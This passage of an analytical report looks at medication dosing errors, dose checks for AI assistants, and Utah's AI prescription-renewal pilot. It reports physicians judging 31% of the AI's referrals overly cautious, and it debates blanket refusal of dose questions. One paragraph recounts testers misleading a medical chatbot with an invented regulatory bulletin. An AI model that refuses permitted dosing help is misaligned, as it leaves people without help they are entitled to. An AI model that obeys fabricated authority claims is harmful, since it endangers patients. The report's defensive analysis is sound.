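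Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than making a warning louder. If the alert appeared for only 0.1% of safe orders, about half of the alerts would be correct, and doctors would have a good reason to read them. A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because many overrides are correct. It also doesn't show how many of the overridden orders led to harm, which a hospital needs to know.

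### New errors from safety technology

Safety technology can also cause errors. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) identifies 22 ways in which the ordering system at a University of Pennsylvania hospital made medication errors more likely, based on interviews, surveys and observation of staff.

The list of doses on the screen showed the sizes that the pharmacy stocked, but some doctors took it as a guide to normal doses. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg and the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, a doctor might order 10 mg and give the patient too little. Staff also had to look through several screens to see all of one patient's medicines, which made it easier to order the same drug twice.

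The study relied heavily on what staff remembered, and it did not count errors or compare the system with paper ordering, so it doesn't contradict the finding that computerised ordering reduces errors overall. It shows that hospitals need to keep looking for problems after they install a system. In another hospital's evaluation, potassium chloride accounted for 101 dose errors in one study period. These errors disappeared after the hospital redesigned the ordering screens for that drug.

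### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

In 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia was in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, the same antibiotic as in the Philadelphia trial, and was given 38½ tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. It is probably the best-known example of safety technology that failed at every step.

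The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital dosed children of his size by weight. His doctor first ordered 5 mg/kg, which came to 193 mg. Each tablet contained 160 mg of the ingredient the dose was based on, so a pharmacist asked her to change the order to match one tablet. She typed "160", but the unit on the screen was still mg/kg, so the computer multiplied 160 by 38.6 and got 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets. Confusing the units in the nitroglycerin case had also multiplied the dose by the patient's weight.

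Several checks could still have stopped the order:

| Check | What it involved | Why the overdose got through |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | Comparing the order with the usual dose | She dismissed it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | Comparing the order with the usual dose | He dismissed it too |
| Pharmacy robot | Packing the tablets on the order | It packed exactly what the order specified |
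| Barcode scan | Comparing the tablets with the order | They matched |
| The nurse's judgement | Comparing the dose with her experience | She had doubts, but the barcode reassured her |

The alerts were correct, but they came among many incorrect ones. A physician quoted in Ophthalmology Business (2017) said he may see an alert like this five to ten times a day. In the same article, Wachter is cited as saying that a person counting out the tablets might have found the number odd and asked about it. The robot that had replaced that person had no rule for refusing a strange order.

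The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or into a vein. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets.

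MDedge reports that staff discovered the mistake only when the boy became anxious and slightly confused and said he felt "numb all over". He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The robot and the barcode scanner worked correctly. They are good at preventing the wrong tablets from reaching a patient, but neither could detect an error in the order itself. The scan made things worse because Levitt took it as a second opinion on the dose. The writer Nicholas Carr, on his blog Rough Type, calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own doubts. A hard stop at ten times the usual dose would have blocked the order, and it would rarely have kept the drug from a patient who needed it.

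### What a barrier needs in order to work

A barrier against wrong doses needs a known safe range. That range is easy to set for a drug that almost everyone takes in similar amounts, but hard to set for opioids, because a patient who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would kill someone else. Suppose children need between 5 and 10 mg/kg of a medicine, and the software blocks anything above 20 mg/kg. A child who should get 5 mg/kg could then receive four times the right dose without triggering the block. Lowering the limit would catch more errors but block more correct orders.

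Hospitals can test the dose limits on infusion pumps before relying on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 601 medication errors reported in a newborn unit and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. The researchers used these 21 errors to design test cases, including rates two, five and ten times too high, and programmed them into pumps for two imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Such tests show which errors the limits would catch and whether ordinary doses would set off false alarms.

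The patient's data must also be right. If someone enters a 12 kg two-year-old's weight in pounds, as 26, software that checks only the dose per kilogram will still accept an order for 20 mg/kg. Checking weight against age could catch this, since 26 kg would be extremely unusual for a two-year-old. Recording weight only in kilograms makes the mistake less likely.

False alarms must be rare because they lead people to stop reading warnings, and a wrong hard stop can delay treatment. This suggests reserving hard stops for doses that almost no patient needs and giving clinicians a quick way to override them, including at night. The weekly default for methotrexate meets this condition well, but the warfarin stop did not, because some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received the combination after the trial, sometimes for good reasons.

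Finally, a barrier has to control the physical act of giving or taking the medicine. A pump with a hard limit will not deliver the drug above the set rate, and a pharmacy can refuse to release a blocked order. A warning on a screen can't physically stop a dose, and neither can an AI assistant that only answers questions. At home, the closest equivalents are the pack, which limits how much medicine is within reach, and the syringe, which helps people measure it accurately, but neither can correct the dose a person has decided to take.

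## Dose checks for AI assistants

A company that runs an AI assistant can put a dose check between the assistant's draft answer and the user. The check is a separate program that calculates the dose itself and holds back the draft if the two doses differ. It can keep many wrong doses from reaching the user, but unlike a pump with a hard limit, it can't control how much medicine the user takes.

### How a check would work

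A sensible design uses the language model to interpret the question, since models handle messy wording well, and ordinary code to calculate the dose, since code does the same calculation the same way every time. The table uses the earlier example of a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a 10 kg child. The assistant's draft answer is 4.7 ml, which is right for a common syrup but not for the drops the parent has.

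| Step | What happens | The paracetamol question |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The model lists the medicine, strength, route, frequency, age, weight and kidney function, and marks what is missing | Paracetamol, by mouth, 10 kg. The strength, the age and any earlier doses are missing |
| Ask | The assistant asks for the missing facts that this dose depends on | The parent replies that the bottle is 100 mg/ml, and that the child is 13 months old and has had none today |
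| Calculate | Ordinary code works out the dose and the volume | 15 mg/kg × 10 kg = 150 mg, and 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 ml |
| Compare | The code converts the draft answer to milligrams and looks up the safe range in a maintained dose database | 4.7 ml × 100 mg/ml = 470 mg, or 47 mg/kg, when the most for one dose is 15 mg/kg |
| Act | The system answers, warns, or blocks the answer and refers the user to a pharmacist | The code blocks the draft, and the parent sees 1.5 ml instead |

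The list of required facts should depend on the medicine. Calculating a paracetamol dose for a healthy toddler doesn't require the child's kidney function, and a parent with a feverish child will abandon a long questionnaire. But kidney function is essential for an 85-year-old woman taking an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. If she doesn't know hers, the code can't calculate a dose and the assistant should send her to a pharmacist.

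The code needs a limit for each dose as well as for each day. The single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol that GPT-4o-mini approved, described earlier, would have passed a check on the daily total alone. For the 10 kg child, five doses of 150 mg come to 750 mg, the daily limit at 75 mg/kg, so the code should block a sixth dose that day even though each dose is correct on its own.

Choosing the database is hard because dosing rules differ between countries. American packs of children's paracetamol generally have "ask a doctor" in place of a dose for children under two. British packs list 120 mg for children from six months to two years, regardless of weight. So the dose for the same 13-month-old could be 150 mg, 120 mg or unspecified, depending on the rule. A check based strictly on the American pack would block every dose for this child, including the right one. Someone with pharmacy training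 has to choose the rule for each country and keep it up to date. A second person should approve each change, because a mistake in the database would affect every user, just as a mistake in a pump's drug library affects every pump.

A check of this kind resists manipulation because nobody can persuade ordinary code to change a dose limit. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) recounts how Mindgard's testers misled Doctronic's public chatbot about OxyContin with an invented regulatory bulletin. The bulletin would not have altered a limit stored in a database that the chatbot can read but not edit. The inputs to the calculation are less secure, since a user who wants a larger dose can give a false weight, and malicious software can change the weight in the user's message.

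### Products that describe a check

Few companies have described a dose check in detail. Doximity sells one called DoseCheck, but the published comparison that favours it is Doximity's own. Doctronic's co-chief executive has said that the company's renewal system checks doses against outside databases, and the company's agreement with Utah describes a comparison with pharmacy records. Amazon Pharmacy has published the most detailed account, which describes a system that checks the directions on prescriptions.

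OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have publicly described a dose check in their general chatbots. The chatbots may have one, but a user could not tell from the answer. It would help if the companies named the dose database and the date of its last update, and published how many wrong answers the check catches and how many correct ones it blocks.

### False alarms and missed errors

Suppose 1% of an assistant's dosing answers are wrong, and a check flags 95% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of correct ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 answers, the check flags 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged answers, or about 16%, are actually wrong.

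An assistant can deal with most alarms before the user sees anything. The check can return the draft to the model along with the calculated dose, and the model can try again, so a false alarm delays the answer by a few seconds. Only an answer that fails twice needs to become a warning or a block. If every alarm became a warning on the screen, users would soon learn to ignore them, as doctors in hospitals do.

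Blocking answers requires much higher specificity, because a false alarm leaves someone without an answer. If the check stopped only one in 1,000 correct answers and still caught 95% of the wrong ones, it would raise about ten false alarms per 10,000 answers, and 90% of its alarms would be true. In practice, a stricter threshold would miss more small errors, so it makes sense to block only large ones.

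In the second calculation, a check that misses 5% of the same 100 wrong answers lets five through, or 0.05% of all answers. This is right only if the check and the assistant fail for unrelated reasons, and often they won't. For example, if a parent sends a blurred photo of the drops, the model may misread the strength as 160 mg per 5 ml, which is the strength of the ordinary syrup. The assistant then gives a dose for the wrong product, and the code, using the same reading, calculates the same 4.7 ml and passes the answer.

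Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 dosing answers and 100 are wrong. A check that catches 95% of the errors leaves 5 wrong answers. If the assistant and the check misread the same information, and the check therefore misses half of the errors, 50 remain, or 0.5% of all answers. The check might still catch 95% of errors in a test that supplies the weight and strength as clean numbers, so developers should test it on whole conversations, including the photos and typing mistakes.

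They can also make the two less dependent on each other. If the parent scans the barcode on the box, the strength comes from a product list, so the model doesn't have to read it. The assistant can also repeat the facts back ("10 kg, drops of 100 mg/ml") and ask the parent to confirm them before it gives a volume. This catches only mistakes the parent would notice, so it fails if the parent wrongly believes the child weighs 14 kg.

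### What a check cannot do

Most people who ask a chatbot about a dose already have the medicine, so a check that withholds the dose can't stop them from taking too much. A man who wants permission to take ten painkillers may take them after a refusal, or ask again with a different story. The check also can't prevent measuring errors. In the trial of measuring tools, parents got a quarter of doses wrong even when they had the right instructions.

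Some correct doses, such as daily methotrexate for some cancers, are outside the usual range, and specialists often prescribe for children in ways the label doesn't cover. A check will flag these doses. If the assistant then tells a woman with epilepsy that her dose is too high, she may reduce it on her own, which could be more dangerous than the dose. It would be better to tell her that the dose is above the usual range, that there may be a good reason for it, and that she should phone her pharmacist before changing anything.

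### Refusing or answering

Some people would rather have assistants refuse every question about doses. Refusal needs no database, is easy to test, and would have prevented the plan that ChatGPT allegedly drafted for Bowen Wan to stop her epilepsy medicine. Someone with a prescription usually has a label with the dose and a pharmacy's phone number.

The case against refusing to give doses depends on where people go instead. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for a dose, and an assistant with a check leaves 20 of them with a wrong one. If the assistant refuses, some people phone a pharmacist or read the label, and 1% of them get the dose wrong. The rest guess or ask a forum, and 10% of them get it wrong. Refusing is worse than checking if 300 people guess or ask a forum, because 37 end up with a wrong dose, but better if only 50 do, because about 15 end up with one. The two policies break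 even at about 110 people, and nobody knows whether the share of real users who would guess or ask a forum is above or below that level.

A blanket refusal also blocks good answers. A parent who asks about a sixth dose of paracetamol needs to know that the child has already had the day's maximum. A woman who mentions that she takes methotrexate every day for arthritis needs to know that daily dosing is probably a mistake.

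The best policy probably depends on the medicine and the request. For a common painkiller with a well-established dose range, giving a checked answer seems safer than refusing. For insulin, warfarin or an opioid, the assistant can explain what the prescription means but should leave any new dose to a clinician, because the right dose depends on tests or past doses that the assistant can't verify. It should not draft a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug. If someone has already taken far too much of a medicine, it should give the number of a poison centre before asking about details such as kidney function.

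### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-documented field trial of such safeguards is in Utah. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic's AI for $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state waived some of its professional licensing rules for the trial.

There is a good argument for trying AI-driven renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello) points out that patients who email for a renewal are asking overloaded prescribers for unpaid work, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. A patient who can't get a renewal may run out of tablets, which is also a dosing error if the treatment was supposed to continue.

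The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out a procedure for renewing prescriptions with AI. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the medicine and dose, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over. Otherwise the AI asks about the medicine's effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. If the software can't read the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

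The AI may not prescribe controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change a treatment, so it can't raise, lower or taper a dose. The original list of 192 medicines also leaves out insulin, warfarin and methotrexate. These limits prevent many of the most dangerous dosing errors. The list still includes some risky drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, two diabetes tablets that can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a headache remedy with butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate.

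An unchanged dose can also become wrong. Patients with an irregular heartbeat usually take 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. The American label halves this dose for people who meet two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dl. A woman who weighs 58 kg and has just turned 80 meets two of them. Her bottle and her pharmacy record both list 5 mg, so they match, but the right dose is now 2.5 mg. The system could catch this only if it had her weight and a rule for apixaban. Since it isn't allowed to change the dose, it would have to refer her to a doctor.

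#### Review and reporting

Under the agreement, doctors review the renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first threshold has since become stricter. To leave the first phase, the system must now handle at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, according to Deseret News (2026).

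Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may not hear about some harms. For example, a patient who bleeds while taking apixaban will go to a hospital, and neither the patient nor the hospital has much reason to tell Doctronic.

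#### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They mainly argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which the prescriber adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new interactions, and makes sure the medicine still works. They warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

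The next day, the state refused to halt the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the programme was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and promised that the AI would do a full medical assessment in every phase. In a separate statement reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions" and said the law did not require it to consult the board.

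The state's answer is good for Phase 1, but the board also worried about what comes later, when at least nine in ten renewals would go out without a doctor's review. The board's description of ordinary renewals is somewhat idealised, since many doctors approve a queue of requests with little more than a glance at each.

#### What the system may not know

Two weeks later, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this dispute in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy record lists the medicines a patient has collected, but not blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or doctors' notes. A specialist may have halved a dose last week while the old prescription still looks active. The office conceded that the missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the programme covers.

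It nevertheless decided against requiring access to the patient's full medical record. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without one, and telehealth doctors often prescribe without one. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that the company record the reason if they decline.

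Part of its argument was that the list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to square with the list itself, which has levothyroxine and metformin on it. The office had cited metformin a few pages earlier as a reason to know a patient's kidney function. It also proposed new conditions for several drugs, and some of these depend on laboratory results:

| Medicine | Proposed condition |
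|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. Start with 30 days, require current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which are steroids | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
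| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These are sensible hard stops, and the steroid rule directly addresses a dosing error. A patient who renews a six-day tapering pack like an ordinary prescription goes back to the highest dose the day after finishing the lowest. The conditions do not name ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the original list.

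The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that Utah has since removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also lists better access to records and a clearer procedure for certain drugs among the improvements.

Critics still doubt that the system has the information it needs. In August, researchers reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that they had found nothing in the public material to show that it can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The AI asks patients about tests and illnesses, but the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that patients forget things or leave them out, according to State of Utah meeting minutes.

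#### Results so far

Before the launch, the company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this result impressed the state. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether an existing dose is still right.

In the programme's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. It is better for a new system to err toward caution, and the state said it was in no hurry to change this.

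The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved, Fierce Healthcare reports. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only renewals the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. This second review also could not catch a dose that the first physician had wrongly approved.

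The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so the problem of shared misreadings applies here too. If a patient on apixaban doesn't mention black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding, the AI and the doctor will probably both approve the renewal. Their agreement shows that they reason alike from the same facts, even if those facts are incomplete. A better test would give the physicians the patient's full medical record for at least a sample of cases and count how often they changed their minds.

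Later figures come from Nonalgorithmic's summary of data that journalists obtained and KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, at most about a quarter. The rest may include people who asked for a medicine that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or gave up. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. That is slightly more than 2% if the reviewed renewals were the same 600 or so that the AI completed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

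Doctronic has reported no adverse events. After about three months, the state had also received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as posing at most a minor to moderate risk. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. With no events in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), even if Doctronic had heard about every case. Doctors also reviewed the renewals before they went out, at least in Phase 1, so the results are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without that review.

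In October, Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because there is no earlier dose to compare it with. At the same time, the state brought in outside evaluators for its new health projects (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

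### AI as a checker of other people's doses

AI can also check doses that people have chosen or typed for errors. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais et al., 2024) describes a system that Amazon Pharmacy uses for the directions on a label. A doctor might write "1 tab po bid", which the pharmacy has to turn into "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day". If someone types "once" instead of "twice", the patient gets half the intended dose.

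The system divides the work much as the dose check described above does. A language model extracts the dose, frequency and other parts of the direction, and ordinary code assembles them into a sentence using pharmacy rules. In a trial in the working pharmacy, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). In a separate test on 1,200 prescriptions, a comparison system that relied on newer general models without those rules produced more than four times as many near misses. These results are good evidence for combining a model with ordinary code.

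The trial counted only near misses, so it doesn't show how many wrong directions reached patients. Like the barcode scanner in San Francisco, the system doesn't check whether the doctor prescribed the right dose.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the records of 277 patients from north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines, including dosing problems. An expert clinician judged its answers. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and cleared 83% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right action for each in only 47% of patients. Most of its failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, for example by applying a standard guideline to someone it didn't suit. Relatively few came from not knowing the medicines.

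A tool like this could help choose which records a pharmacist should read first. If one patient in ten had a problem, about 40% of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for most hospital alerts. It would be poorly suited to changing prescriptions by itself, because its proposed actions were wrong or incomplete for about half of the patients.

An AI that checks a pharmacist's work is safer than one that replaces it, because the patient is no worse off when the AI misses an error, as long as the pharmacist checks as carefully as before. But a pharmacist who sees "no problems found" a hundred times a day may start to read less closely, just as the nurse in San Francisco stopped doubting a dose of 39 tablets once the scanner had confirmed it. A pharmacy could guard against this by having the pharmacist record a decision before seeing the AI's result.

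## Surveillance that could measure the harm

Surveillance means collecting data on harm systematically and continuously. In active surveillance, staff look for cases instead of waiting for someone to send a report. To measure dosing harm from AI assistants, it would have to estimate three quantities:

- how often assistants give a wrong dose in real use
- how often people act on a wrong dose
- whether people who use assistants suffer more or less dosing harm than they would with a search engine, a leaflet or nothing

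The last is the hardest to estimate, but it is the most useful because an assistant could injure thousands of people and still prevent more injuries than it causes.

### Why national totals are not enough

Checking whether hospital visits rise as more people use assistants could miss thousands of visits that assistants caused. Suppose assistants caused 1% of the 1.5 million or more emergency visits that Americans make each year because of adverse drug events. That would be about 15,000 visits, but a 1% rise would be lost in ordinary year-to-year variation. Visits in a much wider category, which also covers other drug-related problems, rose by about 6% in a single year, according to *Drug-related ED visits rose 6% in 2023* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

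The American total is also an estimate. The CDC and its partners count cases at about 60 hospitals and scale them up to the whole country. For 2013 and 2014, they estimated 4.0 visits per 1,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.0. A 1% change would be impossible to detect because the estimate may be off by a quarter.

Changing the definition can move the total much further. The later estimate of 6.1 visits per 1,000 also counts non-therapeutic use. Therapeutic use accounted for 69.1% of those visits, according to Medical Xpress' *Emergency department visits for medication harms are frequent* (2021). That is 4.2 visits per 1,000, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

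New medicines can also change the numbers. American poison centres recorded 1,000 to 1,500 cases a year involving GLP-1 drugs before regulators approved one of them, semaglutide, for obesity in 2021. By 2023 there were more than 8,000, according to HealthDay's *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Boom Linked To Surge In Poison Control Calls* (2026). Chatbot use was also growing by then, so the two would have risen together even if no caller had used a chatbot.

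A fall in the total number of calls can also mislead. American poison centres received 9.3% fewer calls in 2013 than in 2012, mostly because fewer people phoned to identify a tablet. Safety+Health's *Poison control centers* reports that the centres' association thought online resources were a likely reason. Chatbots could reduce calls in the same way without preventing any dosing errors, or increase them by referring worried people to the centres, as happened in France.

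### Asking every patient the same question

Poison centres and emergency departments could ask everyone with a suspected medication error whether they had consulted an AI assistant about the medicine before taking it. The question would have to be limited to use before the dose, because many people will ask a chatbot what to do after an overdose. Staff would have to ask everyone in the same words, not only the patients they suspected of using a chatbot.

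America's Poison Centers already collects data from all 53 American centres in near real time, so one new field recording whether someone had consulted an AI assistant could cover the country. If 2% (an invented share) of the 361,402 therapeutic errors in 2024 had followed a question to an assistant, the field would have identified about 7,200 cases that year, enough to show which medicines and which kinds of error come up most often. For emergency departments, a precedent is *What Did You Google?* (McCarthy, Scott and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed patients about the search terms they had used before they arrived.

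A "yes" to using an AI assistant would not mean that the assistant caused the error. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice. With use this common, some patients will have received a correct answer and then misread the syringe. Staff could reduce misattribution by also asking what dose the assistant gave and requesting a screenshot.

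Poison centre data are biased mainly by who calls. If assistants tell their users to call, the share of callers who have used one will rise even if errors do not. Emergency department data are less affected by this bias, but each department sees few cases. *Italian Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Outpatients’ Adverse Drug Events* reports that monitors in a 12-year project reviewed about 45 million emergency charts and found 61,855 adverse drug events, or 1.4 per 1,000 visits. At that rate, a department with 50,000 visits a year would find about 70 events. If assistants had caused 1% of them, the department would see fewer than one such case a year, and 100 departments of that size would together find about 70 a year.

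The Italian monitors probably missed many events. *Characterization and preventability of adverse drug events* cites studies in which such events accounted for between 0.6% and 12% of emergency visits, and the Italian figure of 0.14% is below that range. Hospitals would need to use the same definition and method for finding cases, or the differences between their counts would be larger than any effect of AI assistants.

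### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

If poison centres and hospitals both keep lists of cases, researchers can use the overlap to roughly estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations by marking a sample, releasing it, and checking what share of a second sample has marks.

Suppose a poison centre lists 40 cases of harm after AI advice and local hospitals list 30, with six people on both lists. The poison centre found six of the hospitals' 30 cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all cases, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2, or 200. The two lists contain only 64 different people, so about 136 cases are missing from both.

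Six matches are very few, so a 95% confidence interval would be wide, from roughly 80 to 280. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. Hospital doctors phone poison centres about their patients, which puts the same people on both lists. If that doubled the overlap to 12, the estimate would fall to 100. But poison centres also treat many callers by phone, which keeps them out of hospital. If that halved the overlap to three, the estimate would rise to 400.

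The calculation also inherits every mistake in the lists, just as scaling up the eight French reports did.

### Comparing people who were harmed with people who were not

A case-control study starts with people who have had the harm (the cases) and finds similar people who have not (the controls). Researchers then compare how many in each group had used an assistant. This suits rare harms because the researchers don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of people and wait for injuries. Here is an invented result:

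| | Asked an assistant before the dose | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Had a harmful dosing error | 60 | 340 |
| Took the same medicine without an error | 40 | 360 |

The odds ratio is (60 ÷ 340) ÷ (40 ÷ 360), or 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.4. This would be some evidence that assistants increase harm. A ratio clearly below 1 would suggest that they prevent it.

Differences in memory could easily produce such a result. People in hospital have gone over the day many times, whereas controls have no reason to remember an uneventful question about ibuprofen. If 15 of the controls had used an assistant and forgotten it, the true ratio would be only 1.1. *The Association between Mobile Phone Use and Severe Traffic Injuries*, a Saudi study, reported that 22.5% of the injured people did not know or remember whether a phone was involved in the crash. Chat histories would help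 a great deal because they are dated and most users can open them on their phones.

The harder problem is that people ask when they are unsure. A mother giving a syrup for the first time is more likely to ask an assistant than a father who has given it ten times, and she is also more likely to make an error, whatever the assistant answers. Researchers could reduce this bias by including only people who looked for advice somewhere, then comparing those who asked an assistant with those who used a search engine, a leaflet or a pharmacist.

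### Reading a sample of conversations

These designs start from people who had an error, so none of them shows how often assistants give a wrong dose in real use. To measure that, someone has to read ordinary conversations. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* notes that expert review is the standard way to find adverse drug events but is slow and expensive.

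A trigger tool is a list of clues that suggest harm, such as an order for an antidote. A reviewer who finds a clue then reads the record closely to see what happened. *Use of a trigger tool to detect adverse drug reactions* (de Almeida, Romualdo and colleagues, 2017) describes the use of this low-cost method in an emergency department. *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool* (Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues, 2023) describes a team at a Finnish hospital that reviewed ten randomly chosen patients at a time and covered 834 records in five years. Software can now search for the clues. *Drug‐Event Pairs as Indicators for the Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes electronic triggers as moderately effective and less burdensome than older methods.

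Triggers for conversations with an assistant could include:

- a dose above the limit in a maintained database
- a volume with no strength
- a plan to stop or taper a prescribed medicine
- a new symptom that the user mentions after taking a dose
- a different dose when the user repeats the question

Pharmacists would read the flagged conversations, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the triggers miss. Suppose the triggers flag 500 of 10,000 dosing conversations and pharmacists find a wrong dose in 100 of them. They also read 500 of the other 9,500 and find two more wrong doses. Scaling up from that sample gives an estimated 38 missed errors, for a total of 138, or about 1.4% of all dosing conversations. But with only two errors in the sample, the number missed could be from 5 to 137, so the sample of unflagged conversations would need to be much larger.

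#### Conversations that users donated

The closest published example is *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model from another company, rated each answer for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards.

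The study rated between 21% and 26% of health conversations in each country as high-risk. For questions about managing a condition, the figure was 40% to 48%. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and classed a quarter as harmful treatment advice. That category includes both dosage guidance for prescription drugs without safeguards and unsafe home remedies, so the study gives no separate rate for wrong doses.

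The ratings got worse when the model also had facts from the user's earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or past surgery. About one in four conversations that had seemed low-risk were then rated high-risk. A normal dose of ibuprofen, for example, can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer, but reviewers who see only one question and one answer would mark that dose as correct.

The high-risk share rose with each main generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.2, it fell only in India and Nigeria. Kousar and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested OpenAI's models on painkillers. The studies measured different things, and part of the rise could come from the scoring. Each conversation got the score of its worst answer, so if conversations with newer models are longer, they have more chances to score badly.

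Another reason for caution is that the donors were crowdworkers who volunteered for payment, so they don't represent each country's users. The researcher who read the 128 conversations also knew that the model had flagged them, and people find faults more easily when they expect them. Nobody checked what the users did next. But the study shows that outsiders can collect real conversations without a company's help, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose it as a prototype for monitoring assistants after release.

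### Following people up

To learn whether people act on a wrong dose, researchers have to find out what happened after the conversation. They could ask consenting users a few days later, or link their chats to their health records.

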